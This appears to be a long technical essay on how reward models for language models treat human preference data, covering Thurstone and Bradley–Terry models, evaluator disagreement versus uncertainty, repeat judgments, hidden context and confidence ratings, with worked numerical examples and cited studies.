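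The spreads also depend on how we choose to measure value. An evaluator picks whichever option seems better, so we could stretch one end of the value scale and squeeze the other without changing any choices. Thurstone dealt with this by defining his scale as the one on which the perceived values of an option follow a bell curve. He believed experiments could test whether one scale does this for all the options at once, but he admitted he had no proof that one does.

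### An early attempt to estimate the spreads

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone tried to estimate a separate spread for each option from real choices. He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school all 78 possible pairs of 13 nationalities and groups, and asked them to underline the one in each pair that they would rather associate with. In the instructions, he told pupils who found a pair difficult to "simply underline one of them anyway". He also explained that two nationalities liked about equally would get about the same number of underlinings. A pupil who couldn't decide and a pupil who liked both equally therefore gave the same kind of answer.

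Thurstone first fitted Case V, which assumes equal spreads, and used the fitted values to predict each split. For example, he predicted that 82.5% would choose Canadians over Spaniards, and 79.9% did. Over all 78 pairs, the average discrepancy was 3.55 percentage points. He then allowed the spreads to differ. When attitudes toward a nationality vary a lot, its splits change less from one comparison to the next, and he used this to estimate its spread. The average discrepancy fell to 2.49 points.

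With 250 pupils, sampling error would produce an average discrepancy of about 2.5 points at most, so the misfit of Case V was probably more than chance. The improvement is weaker evidence that the estimated spreads are right, because the second fit had twelve more numbers to adjust. Thurstone thought the errors in these estimates were "undoubtedly large" and trusted them only for orders of magnitude. The largest spread was for Jews, which he took to mean that the pupils' attitudes varied more towards Jews than towards any other group. He was attributing the spread to disagreement between pupils, but the calculation can't distinguish this from pupils being unsure.

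Training data for reward models rarely allow even this much. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public chatbot arena where people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. Such data could be used to estimate how consistently people judge each chatbot. When each response is compared with only one other, the comparisons don't form a network from which to estimate the spreads.

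### Checking three options against one another

Where three options do meet each other, the Bradley–Terry model makes a prediction that we can test. Suppose A beats B 60–40 and B beats C 60–40. Log-odds add up under the model, so the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ over } C)}{P(C \text{ over } A)} = 1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25, \qquad P(A \text{ over } C) = \frac{2.25}{3.25} \approx 69\%.$$

The Thurstone model with equal spreads also predicts 69%.

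If A actually beats C 87–13, the model is wrong, but there are several possible explanations. One is that B is harder to judge. Suppose A is better than B by 0.8, B is better than C by 0.8, and the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 for A and C and 3 for B. Then A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and A beats C 87–13. The larger errors in judging B pull both of its splits towards 50–50, so the size of the gap between A and C is clear only when they are compared directly.

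Firm disagreement explains the numbers just as well. Suppose every evaluator is sure of their ranking, and 33% rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, 27% rank them A, C, B, 27% rank them B, A, C, and 13% rank them C, B, A. The splits are again 60–40 for A over B, 60–40 for B over C, and 87–13 for A over C. Other mixtures of firm rankings could keep the first two splits at 60–40 while giving A any share from 20% to 100% against C.

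The check can detect differences in spread among the three pairs, but it also can't detect a spread that is large for all of them. Suppose three summaries are each better than the next by 0.25, with a spread of 1 for every pair, and three drug answers are each better than the next by 2.5, with a spread of 10. Both sets give 60–40, 60–40 and 69–31, so both pass the check.

Comparing the observed share for A over C with the predicted share isn't a very sensitive test either. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 8 points, so the test would often miss the difference between a true share of 80% and a predicted share of 69%.

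An overall measure of fit can be even less informative. In the documentation for a program that fits Thurstone's model, Revelle runs the program on 100 random orderings and reports that the fit is "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". Random orderings produce splits close to 50–50 for every pair. A model that gives every option the same score predicts 50–50 splits, so its errors are small.

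### What training does with soft and hard labels

Suppose a dataset records the 60–40 split as a soft label of 0.6. With $d = r_A - r_B$ for the reward gap, the loss for the pair is

$$L(d) = -0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$. Training reduces the loss until the slope is zero, which happens when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$ and so $d = 0.405$. Further training on the same pair doesn't move the gap from there.

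A hundred separate labels for the same pair, 60 for A and 40 for B, lead to the same gap $d$ as a soft label of 0.6. Each win for A contributes $1 - \sigma(d)$ to the gradient that raises the gap, and each win for B contributes $\sigma(d)$ to the gradient that lowers it. At $d = 0.405$, the 60 wins for A contribute 0.4 each and the 40 wins for B contribute 0.6 each, so both sides total 24 and the gap doesn't change. Soft labels keep the split, which a majority vote would have turned into a win for A. But the close pair and the unclear pair have the same label, so they get the same target.

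With only one hard label, by contrast, the slope is $\sigma(d) - 1$ if A won, which is negative however large the gap is. A reward model that could score each response independently would keep widening the gap in the winner's favour throughout training, whichever response won. Learning a distribution of quality for each response doesn't avoid this. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a single label pushes the winner's distribution towards the highest rating and the loser's towards the lowest.

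A reward model uses the same network to score every response, so it can't score each one independently. Sun and colleagues describe the task as a regression on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. An update for one pair also changes the rewards of texts with similar embeddings. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 questions about drug doses, each with one comparison, and the network treats them all alike. If the better answer wins 600 times, the updates balance when its reward is 0.405 higher than the other answer's, the same gap as for a single pair with 1,000 labels split 600 to 400.

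The result therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as alike. Suppose half the dose questions are about common painkillers, which evaluators know well, so the right dose wins 99% of the time. The other half are about rare drugs, where it wins 60%. Across both kinds, the right dose wins 79.5% of the time, so a network that doesn't distinguish them learns a gap of $\ln(0.795/0.205)$, or about 1.36, for every pair. That gap is too small for the painkillers and too large for the rare drugs, even as a summary of how people choose.

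Even if a network has enough data to tell the two kinds of question apart and predicts the preference probabilities perfectly, it will still give the close pair and the unclear pair the same reward gap. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and training comes close enough to the best fit, but this guarantee covers only the probabilities.

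Similar wording can also make a reward gap small. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider two responses so alike that any network of the kind they study must give them almost the same score. Even if everyone prefers the same response, scoring the two equally gives such a network nearly the lowest loss possible, so learning which one is better would barely reduce the loss. Two drug answers that differ only in the dose, 5 mg or 50 mg, might be such a pair. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, and a real network may well learn to separate these two. Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a larger gap for pairs that differ more in meaning. This would help with the drug answers only if the measure of meaning treats a tenfold difference in dose as large.

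## Splits made by evaluators who are sure but disagree

Every evaluator has some chance of choosing A over B, and A's share of the pooled choices is the average of those chances. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A, the share is 60%. The share is also 60% in the divided pair, where 60 evaluators in 100 always choose the detailed answer and the other 40 always choose the brief one. When each evaluator's judgement is fixed in this way, A's share is the fraction of evaluators who prefer A. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes preference data in these terms.

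When 60% of evaluators are sure that A is better and the rest are sure that B is, the 60% is the chance that the next evaluator will choose A if the researcher doesn't know who that will be, not how confident any evaluator is. One answer per evaluator can't distinguish this group from one in which everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A, but a second answer from the same people can.

### Asking the same people again

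Suppose each evaluator judges the pair twice. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, independently of their other answer, both answers are A with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both are B with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so an evaluator's two answers match 52% of the time. In the divided pair, they match every time. Ten evaluators would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, because with a true match rate of 52%, all ten would repeat their answers only about once in 700 tries.

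Real groups of evaluators probably lie somewhere in between. Write $p_i$ for one evaluator's chance of choosing A and $p$ for the average over all evaluators. Two answers from the same person then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

If half the evaluators choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, the overall split is still 60–40. The variance of these rates across evaluators is 0.09, so an evaluator asked the same question twice gives the same answer 70% of the time on average.

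Without the variance term, the formula gives the rate at which two different evaluators agree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use this to isolate the stable differences between people. They subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer from the rate at which two people disagree. Two people disagree 48% of the time in all these examples, but the difference is 0 percentage points if everyone has the same 60% chance, 18 for the mixture of 90% and 30%, and 48 for the divided pair.

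The repeat test can't distinguish the close pair from the unclear pair, because people who make fresh errors each time repeat their answers 52% of the time in both. It also can't show how many answers are random. Saravanan and colleagues allow for evaluators who have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose, and their formulas imply that up to 80% of the answers behind a 60–40 split could be random picks. The split reaches that maximum in the version of the drug example where a fifth of the evaluators can check the dose and the rest pick at random. Those evaluators would repeat their answers 60% of the time, but so would a group with no random pickers in which half the evaluators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time.

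The calculation also assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes a one-time mistake look like a stable view. The participants who judged pairs again for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so three days later and could not see their earlier choices. To learn how much of the disagreement in that study was stable, we would also need to know how often different people agreed on the same pairs.

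*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative around people, repeats some scenarios to separate personal preference from careless answering. Every participant answers the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice, and people whose answers are more stable count for more in the results. This reduces the influence of people who answer at random, but it gives full weight to anyone who makes the same mistake both times.

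Giving less weight to inconsistent annotators can also change the majority's judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had similar averages. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

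### What the missing facts would add

Suppose 60% of evaluators know the right drug dose, and the other 40% are sure of a wrong one because they once read an outdated leaflet. Everyone repeats their answer when asked again, just as in the divided pair. But these evaluators have the same values, since they all want the answer with the correct dose. Repeating the question can therefore separate passing error from a stable difference, but it doesn't show whether the stable difference comes from ignorance or from differing values.

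A stable difference may also come from how people read the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so no consistency check will reveal the misunderstanding. A developer might offer different responses to people who want different things, but should rewrite the instructions if people only read the question differently.

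Supplying the facts separates the false belief from the divided pair. Given the current leaflet, the 40% who had the dose wrong switch, and the split becomes 100–0. The evaluators of the divided pair already have both answers in front of them and can see how long each one is, so they have nothing to look up. Combining the two tests gives a different result for each of the cases so far:

| Source of the 60–40 split | How often a person's two answers agree | Split once everyone has the facts |
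|---|---|---|
| Close pair, fresh errors | 52% | 60–40 |
| Unclear pair, fresh errors | 52% | over 99–1 |
| A fifth can check the dose, the rest toss coins | 60% | 100–0 |
| 40% have a fixed false belief about the dose | 100% | 100–0 |
| Divided pair | 100% | 60–40 |

In practice the last column is harder to fill in. Evaluators may prefer brief answers because they believe the extra detail never matters, and evidence that it sometimes does could change their preference. If the evaluators still disagree after reading the leaflet, they may have different values, or the researcher may have supplied the wrong facts.

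New evidence doesn't always bring annotators into agreement. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had five annotators judge whether a statement followed from a photo caption, contradicted it, or did neither. The same five later judged the statement against the photo itself. Of 225 statements, disagreement fell on 63 and rose on 85. On another 27, all five switched together from one label to another. The photo replaced the caption, so annotators got different evidence rather than strictly more. One changed vote was enough to count as a rise or fall, so some of this movement could be ordinary wavering.

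The annotators also rated how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 6. When they judged the captions, their ratings averaged 5.39 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items where they split three to two. Annotators in the minority can evidently feel fairly sure of their answer, at least when judging what follows from a caption.

### Why people disagree about responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of responses to prompts. In MultiPref, annotators chose one response or a tie and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two scores as that person's preference.

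They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

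| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
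| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and it also divides the evaluators of the divided pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The drug answers belong in the errors category, because evaluators may miss a false statement or differ on how much it matters.

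These figures reveal little about how common close pairs are, because the definition leaves out pairs on which every annotator had at most a slight preference. They also depend on how the researchers read the examples. When three of the researchers labelled 50 fresh examples from each dataset to check their agreement, it was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A reader who sees that one response is longer than the other may still not know whether an annotator firmly prefers long answers or chose on a whim.

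Disagreements over unclear prompts are hard to classify. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and includes disagreement that better instructions would resolve. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Only the person who wrote the prompt could settle which they meant, and two annotators may each be confident in a different reading.

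Some disagreement does come with indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how annotators read the responses they compare, found that those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed. Going back and forth could be a sign of doubt, but it could also be a careful way to compare two responses that divide people for other reasons.

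*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) proposes separately recording how much annotators disagree, how reliable each one is, and how confident each one feels. It treats disagreement among reliable, confident annotators as uncertainty in the item itself. The evaluators who trust the outdated leaflet would count as reliable and confident, although the current leaflet settles the question.

Few datasets would support such an analysis. Jha points out that preference datasets with several annotators rarely keep each person's labels. PRISM, a large collection of rated conversations, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the more widely used datasets also rarely have the same person rate the same output twice.

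### How reward models handle disputed pairs

With enough data, a Bradley–Terry model should at least distinguish a disputed pair from a nearly unanimous one, since the reward gap is 0.405 for a 60–40 pair and about 4.6 for a 99–1 pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real data. They trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. All were built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. The table shows the average probability the reward models assigned to an evaluator preferring the higher-scored response.

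| Pairs in the test set | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Disputed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

Training on every label made the predictions less extreme for all three kinds of pair, but predictions for disputed pairs were still much like those for agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small reward gap identifies pairs with significant disagreement. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

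The theory is right about what unlimited data would do. But a reward model has only the texts to go on when it predicts whether people will disagree, and these datasets may be too small for it to learn to do that. The lower numbers for ties suggest that the models did learn something about near-equality. Perhaps tied responses tend to resemble each other and so get similar rewards, while a long answer and a short one are easy to score differently. If so, a small reward gap in practice is some evidence that people would call a tie, but a large gap is poor evidence that they agree.

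Reward models that predict a distribution for each response did better. One predicts the mean and variance of each response's reward, and scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another predicts the distribution of annotators' scores from 1 to 5, and scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even that model would rank a disputed pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

### One reward for a mixed population

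*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. An evaluator's identity is hidden context when a dataset pools everyone's choices. The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If the chatbot is trained on their choices, it mentions the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

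To put numbers on this, suppose 60% of users prefer an answer without the grant by 1 unit of value, and 40% prefer the answer with it by 10. Averaged over everyone, including the grant is better by

$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4.$$

But the choices split 60–40 against it, so the fitted reward gap favours leaving it out by 0.405. If the 40% had preferred the grant by only 1 unit, leaving it out would be better on average by 0.2, but the choices would be the same, so no method that uses only the choices can get the average right for both populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any learning rule, there is some population for which it ranks the options differently from their average value.

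Averaging also requires a unit that means the same for everyone, and somebody has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim the average is always the right goal, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

With more than two options, the reward ranking may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score that here equals an option's average share of wins against the others. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60–40, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, for an average of 70%. The fit therefore gives B a higher reward than A, by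 about 0.31, even though 60% of evaluators prefer A.

The evaluators in the majority could change this result by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A on top. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives annotators this kind of incentive. In typical reward-model data, each response is compared with only one other, so the effect would have to come through comparisons of similar texts, and a single annotator would find it hard to exploit.

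Hidden context is harmless when it shifts each option's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same reasonably behaved distribution. The fitted rewards then rank the options by their average value. A Thurstone model with equal spreads meets this condition, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count an evaluator's momentary errors as hidden context. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet it, because income matters far more for one answer than for the other.

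Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible values for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance and fits them to the choices with the Thurstone formula, which leaves their overall scale undetermined. They tested the method on a dataset with a known hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in value for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, but 53% for one trained on both.

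The method thus detected that something was missing without information about the two instructions, but it would not have shown what was missing. Fixed false beliefs, different values and momentary errors can all widen the predicted range. A wide range for an answer about a drug could mean that people want different things from the answer or that few of them can check the dose.

The cause of a split may not matter for some purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range did so for 13%, and it recognised helpful answers with 66% accuracy, compared with 68%. This cautious rule lowers the score of any answer with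 a wide predicted range, whether the evaluators disagree about what they want or about the facts.

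## What a confidence rating measures

When an evaluator picks A, a researcher can also ask, "How sure are you that A is better?" The answer is a confidence rating. People who compare the drug answers may report doubt because they are unsure of their judgment, but someone who sees two summaries as nearly equal also has reason to doubt that A is better. Whether the two groups' ratings differ depends on what evaluators expect before they read the options and on how well they know their own errors.

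### What an ideal evaluator would report

Suppose an evaluator perceives a value gap of $x$ between A and B, equal to the true gap plus an error with spread $s$. An ideal evaluator knows $s$ and reports the probability that the option they chose is better. *Evidence or Confidence* (2023), a paper on how people decide when to stop deliberating, uses essentially this definition. We calculated the figures below for the close and unclear pairs from this definition and the Thurstone model; they are not experimental results.

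Assume first that the evaluator has no expectation about how large value gaps tend to be. Their confidence is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|x|}{s}\right).$$

Someone who sees one summary as better by 0.8, with a spread of 1, should be $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%, sure that it is better. Someone who sees one drug answer as better by 8, with a spread of 10, should also be 79% sure.

The same is true of the whole range of ratings. Confidence here depends only on $x/s$, the perceived gap measured in spreads. The two pairs have the same value gap in spreads, so for both, $x/s$ follows a bell curve with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1. Each level of confidence is therefore as common for one pair as for the other, and the average is 75% for both. A researcher could not tell the pairs apart from these ratings, however many they collected.

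### Expectations about the size of value gaps

An evaluator who has compared many answers has some idea of how much answers usually differ. If one answer seems better by 8 and real gaps are rarely larger than 6, the evaluator should suspect that much of the 8 is error. Suppose they expect gaps to have a mean of zero, so that either option is equally likely to be better, and a standard deviation of $\tau$. Their confidence becomes

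$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|x|}{s}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\right).$$

The extra factor is close to 1 when the spread is small compared with the gaps the evaluator expects, and close to 0 when the spread is much larger. With $\tau = 3$, it is 0.95 for the close pair and 0.29 for the unclear pair. The person who saw a difference of 0.8 between the summaries is still 78% sure, but the person who saw a difference of 8 between the drug answers is only 59% sure.

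Average confidence is now 75% for the close pair and 59% for the unclear pair. The pairs differ even more in how often confidence is above 80%, which happens in 39% of judgements of the close pair and fewer than 1% of judgements of the unclear pair. With ideal evaluators, ten ratings of each pair would usually be enough to tell the pairs apart, whereas the bonus of 0.5 needed thousands of comparisons. A single rating isn't enough, because 20% of the ratings for the close pair and 61% of those for the unclear pair are below 60%.

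The average can also hide differences between evaluators. Suppose a fifth of them can check the dose and the rest toss coins. The fifth who can check are 100% sure and the rest are 50% sure. The average is 60%, almost the same as for the unclear pair, but the individual ratings fall into two groups. For the divided pair, everyone is sure, so the average is close to 100%.

### Adding a strength rating

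A strength rating asks how much better the chosen option is. An ideal evaluator would report the gap they expect after allowing for error:

$$x\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

With $\tau = 3$, the person who saw a difference of 0.8 between the summaries reports 0.72, and the person who saw a difference of 8 between the drug answers reports 0.66. If we count ratings in favour of B as negative, the average rating is about 0.23 for the close pair and 0.21 for the unclear pair. These averages are similar even though the true value gaps differ by a factor of ten, because evaluators of the drug answers know how unreliable their impressions are and discount them by more than 90%.

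These averages are so similar partly because of the number we chose for $\tau$. Other expectations give quite different results:

| Standard deviation of expected gaps ($\tau$) | Average confidence, close pair | Average confidence, unclear pair | Average strength, close pair | Average strength, unclear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 75% | 75% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 75% | 70% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
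| 3 | 75% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 70% | 53% | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Only the strength ratings distinguish the pairs when there is no expectation, and only the confidence ratings are much use when $\tau = 3$. When $\tau = 1$, the strength ratings are misleading because they make the gap between the summaries look larger than the gap between the drug answers.

The two ratings together do better. In the example with $\tau = 3$, 78% confidence means that the expected gap is 0.76 standard deviations above zero, and 59% means that it is 0.23. Dividing the strength ratings by these numbers gives 0.72/0.76 = 0.95 for the summaries and 0.66/0.23 = 2.9 for the drug answers. This ratio, which we can call $u$, is the standard deviation of the evaluator's remaining uncertainty about the value gap. For any given $\tau$, it is larger when the spread is larger. A researcher who also knows $\tau$ can recover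 the spread itself from

$$\frac{1}{s^2}=\frac{1}{u^2}-\frac{1}{\tau^2},$$

which gives 1 for the summaries and 10 for the drug answers. Multiplying by 0.25, as in the bonus test, then gives the value gaps.

In practice, the estimate for the unclear pair would be very sensitive to small errors in $u$. If $u$ were 5% too low, the estimated spread would be 6.6 rather than 10. If it were 5% too high, no spread could explain it, because an ideal evaluator never ends up more uncertain about the gap than they started. The calculation also needs strength ratings in units of value, which labels like "slightly better" and "much better" don't provide.

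### Confidence in choices between snacks

Experiments can test whether people's confidence falls when their judgements are less reliable. In *Confidence in value-based choice* (2013), De Martino, Fleming and colleagues asked 20 hungry people to choose between snacks. Each person made 340 choices, seeing every pair twice, and after each choice rated how confident they were that it was "the right one for you". They later bid up to £3 for each snack, under rules that made it best to bid what the snack was worth to them. The difference between a person's bids for two snacks measures the gap in value between them.

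Confidence rose with the difference in bids, but that difference explained only 17.7% of the variance in an average person's ratings. Much of the rest could come from momentary error, which the ideal model also includes. For a single pair with a fixed value gap, an ideal evaluator is sometimes barely over 50% sure and sometimes nearly certain, depending on the gap they perceive each time.

Momentary error doesn't fully explain the confidence ratings, though. For 19 of the 20 people, the two ratings of the same pair were related even after De Martino and colleagues allowed for the difference in bids. So something lasting about each pair, besides the gap between the bids, affected confidence. It could be the spread, if some snacks were consistently harder to compare than others, or a part of the true value gap that the bids didn't measure.

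Low confidence also predicted changes of mind. People reversed 14.7% of their choices when they saw the same pair again. On a scale from 0 to 500, their first confidence rating averaged 211 for choices they later reversed and 340 for choices they repeated. By itself, this shows only that confidence follows the ratio of the value gap to the spread, since people often reverse their choice when that ratio is small. But confidence still predicted reversals after De Martino and colleagues controlled for the difference in bids. This is some evidence that people can sense their own spread, to the extent that bids measure value well.

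Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, tested this more directly by measuring how much people's valuations varied. Their 33 participants rated how much they wanted to eat each of 64 foods, then unexpectedly were asked to rate them all again. A large change between the two ratings suggests that the person has no settled view of the food. The participants then chose between two foods up to 240 times and rated their confidence after each choice. Brus and colleagues counted a choice as consistent if the person picked the food with the higher average rating. The table shows standardised effects.

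| Feature of the pair | Effect on consistency | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger difference between the foods' average ratings | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| More variation between first and second ratings | −0.15 | 0.01 (not reliable) |
| Higher total value of the two foods | 0.01 (not reliable) | 0.28 |

The two columns come from different kinds of regression, so sizes are easier to compare within a column than across columns. The middle row matters most for telling the close pair from the unclear pair. People chose less consistently when their ratings of the foods varied more, but they weren't reliably less confident. The same was true of people with more variable ratings compared with people with less variable ones.

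An ideal evaluator would become less confident as the spread rose, whether or not it had expectations about gap sizes. Two ratings per food give only a rough measure of the spread, and that roughness might have hidden a small effect. But the measure predicted consistency, so it should have detected a large effect on confidence too.

People did seem to notice some other sources of error. Brus and colleagues used eye movements to estimate how much each person neglected the food they weren't looking at. Confidence was higher when they neglected it less. Confidence was also related to noise in the final comparison, though this result relies on a fairly elaborate model of how people choose. An evaluator of texts might similarly notice that they had only skimmed answer B, but not that they would have remembered a different dose yesterday.

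The bottom row of the table shows that people were more confident when they liked both foods, although they were no more consistent. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) found the same pattern when people chose among three options. If this pattern extends to responses from a language model, two good answers would get higher confidence ratings than two bad ones with the same value gap and spread. Researchers should therefore compare confidence ratings across pairs of similar overall quality.

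Other evidence suggests that people's doubts about value do affect their confidence. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, report that people's certainty about each option's value influenced both the consistency of their choices and their confidence in them. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* found a weak relationship between certainty and confidence (p = 0.047) and none between certainty and consistency, almost the reverse of what Brus and colleagues found. The results may differ because participants in the triplet study reported how certain they felt, while Brus and colleagues looked at how much people's ratings changed. People's reports of certainty and confidence may agree with each other without being a good measure of how much their judgements vary.

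A low confidence rating is therefore rather weak evidence of a large spread. But the snack and food experiments may be a poor guide to the drug answers. People know what they like to eat, and none of the participants lacked a fact that would have settled the question. An evaluator who has never heard of a drug might be much more aware of their ignorance.

### Certainty in surveys

Economists who survey people on what they would pay for a cleaner river or a protected forest often worry that the answers are careless or unrealistic. Some therefore ask respondents how certain they are of each choice. *Tough and easy choices* (2011) analysed two such surveys on how people value nature. Respondents were more certain when the difference in utility between the option they chose and the best alternative was larger.

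Researchers estimate utility differences from choices, and as Hess and Train explained, choices show how large a utility difference is only relative to the noise. The close pair and the unclear pair would therefore have the same estimated utility difference. So although the finding seems to suggest that certainty measures the value gap, we can't tell from it whether respondents would be less certain about the unclear pair.

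Asking how difficult a choice was has a similar problem. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, survey respondents rated the difficulty of each choice, and their ratings depended on both how similar the options were in utility and how complex they were. An evaluator could find the two summaries hard to choose between because they are so similar, and the drug answers hard because there is so much to check. If the evaluator writes "hard to choose" beside both pairs, that doesn't tell the researcher which kind of difficulty they mean.

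*Tough and easy choices* also found that people with higher incomes were more certain, and some evidence that men were more certain than women. Respondents may have become more certain as they went along in the survey that described the landscape in generic terms, but this effect did not appear in the other survey, which described it more specifically. People may become surer of their answer to a vague question as they get used to it, so the order in which evaluators see pairs could affect their ratings.

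### Evaluators who don't know what they are missing

The ideal evaluator knows how large their errors are. Suppose people comparing the drug answers half remember a leaflet and assume they remember it correctly, so they think their spread is 1 when it is really 10. With $\tau = 3$, their average confidence would be 97%, although they would still choose the right answer only 60% of the time. A researcher looking at the confidence ratings might well mistake this for a divided pair.

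Adding strength ratings could make matters worse. These evaluators discount the difference they see by only 10%, so combining the two ratings gives a spread of 1 and a value gap of 0.25. The unclear pair would look exactly like the close pair. The one sign of a problem would be that strength ratings from different evaluators vary about ten times as much as a spread of 1 implies. But evaluators with different values can also give very different strength ratings, so this variation wouldn't prove that the result was wrong.

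One remedy is to include some questions with known answers. A pharmacist could supply the right doses for 100 pairs, and a researcher could check how often each evaluator was right when they said they were 90% sure. An evaluator is well calibrated if they were right 90% of the time in those cases and their other ratings also match their accuracy. If they were right only 70% of the time when they said 90%, the researcher can treat their "90%" as 70% from then on.

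The correction may not carry over to other kinds of question. An evaluator who says "90%" about every drug may be right far more often about common painkillers than about rare drugs. A single corrected rating would then be too low for the painkillers and too high for the rare drugs, where an accurate rating matters most. The reward gap of a network that does not distinguish the two kinds of drug has the same problem.

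A researcher can also reward honest ratings. One method penalizes evaluators by the squared difference between their stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An evaluator with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if they say "60%" and 0.33 if they say "90%". This gives evaluators a reason to report their doubts, but it can reveal errors they don't know they are making only if they see their scores.

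Questions of taste have no external correct answer, so De Martino and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if the person picked the snack on which they bid more. Choices made with high confidence were more accurate than those made with low confidence, but some people's confidence ratings distinguished accurate from inaccurate choices much better than others' did. A developer could similarly check how well an evaluator's confidence in a quick choice predicts whether they make the same choice after a longer look.

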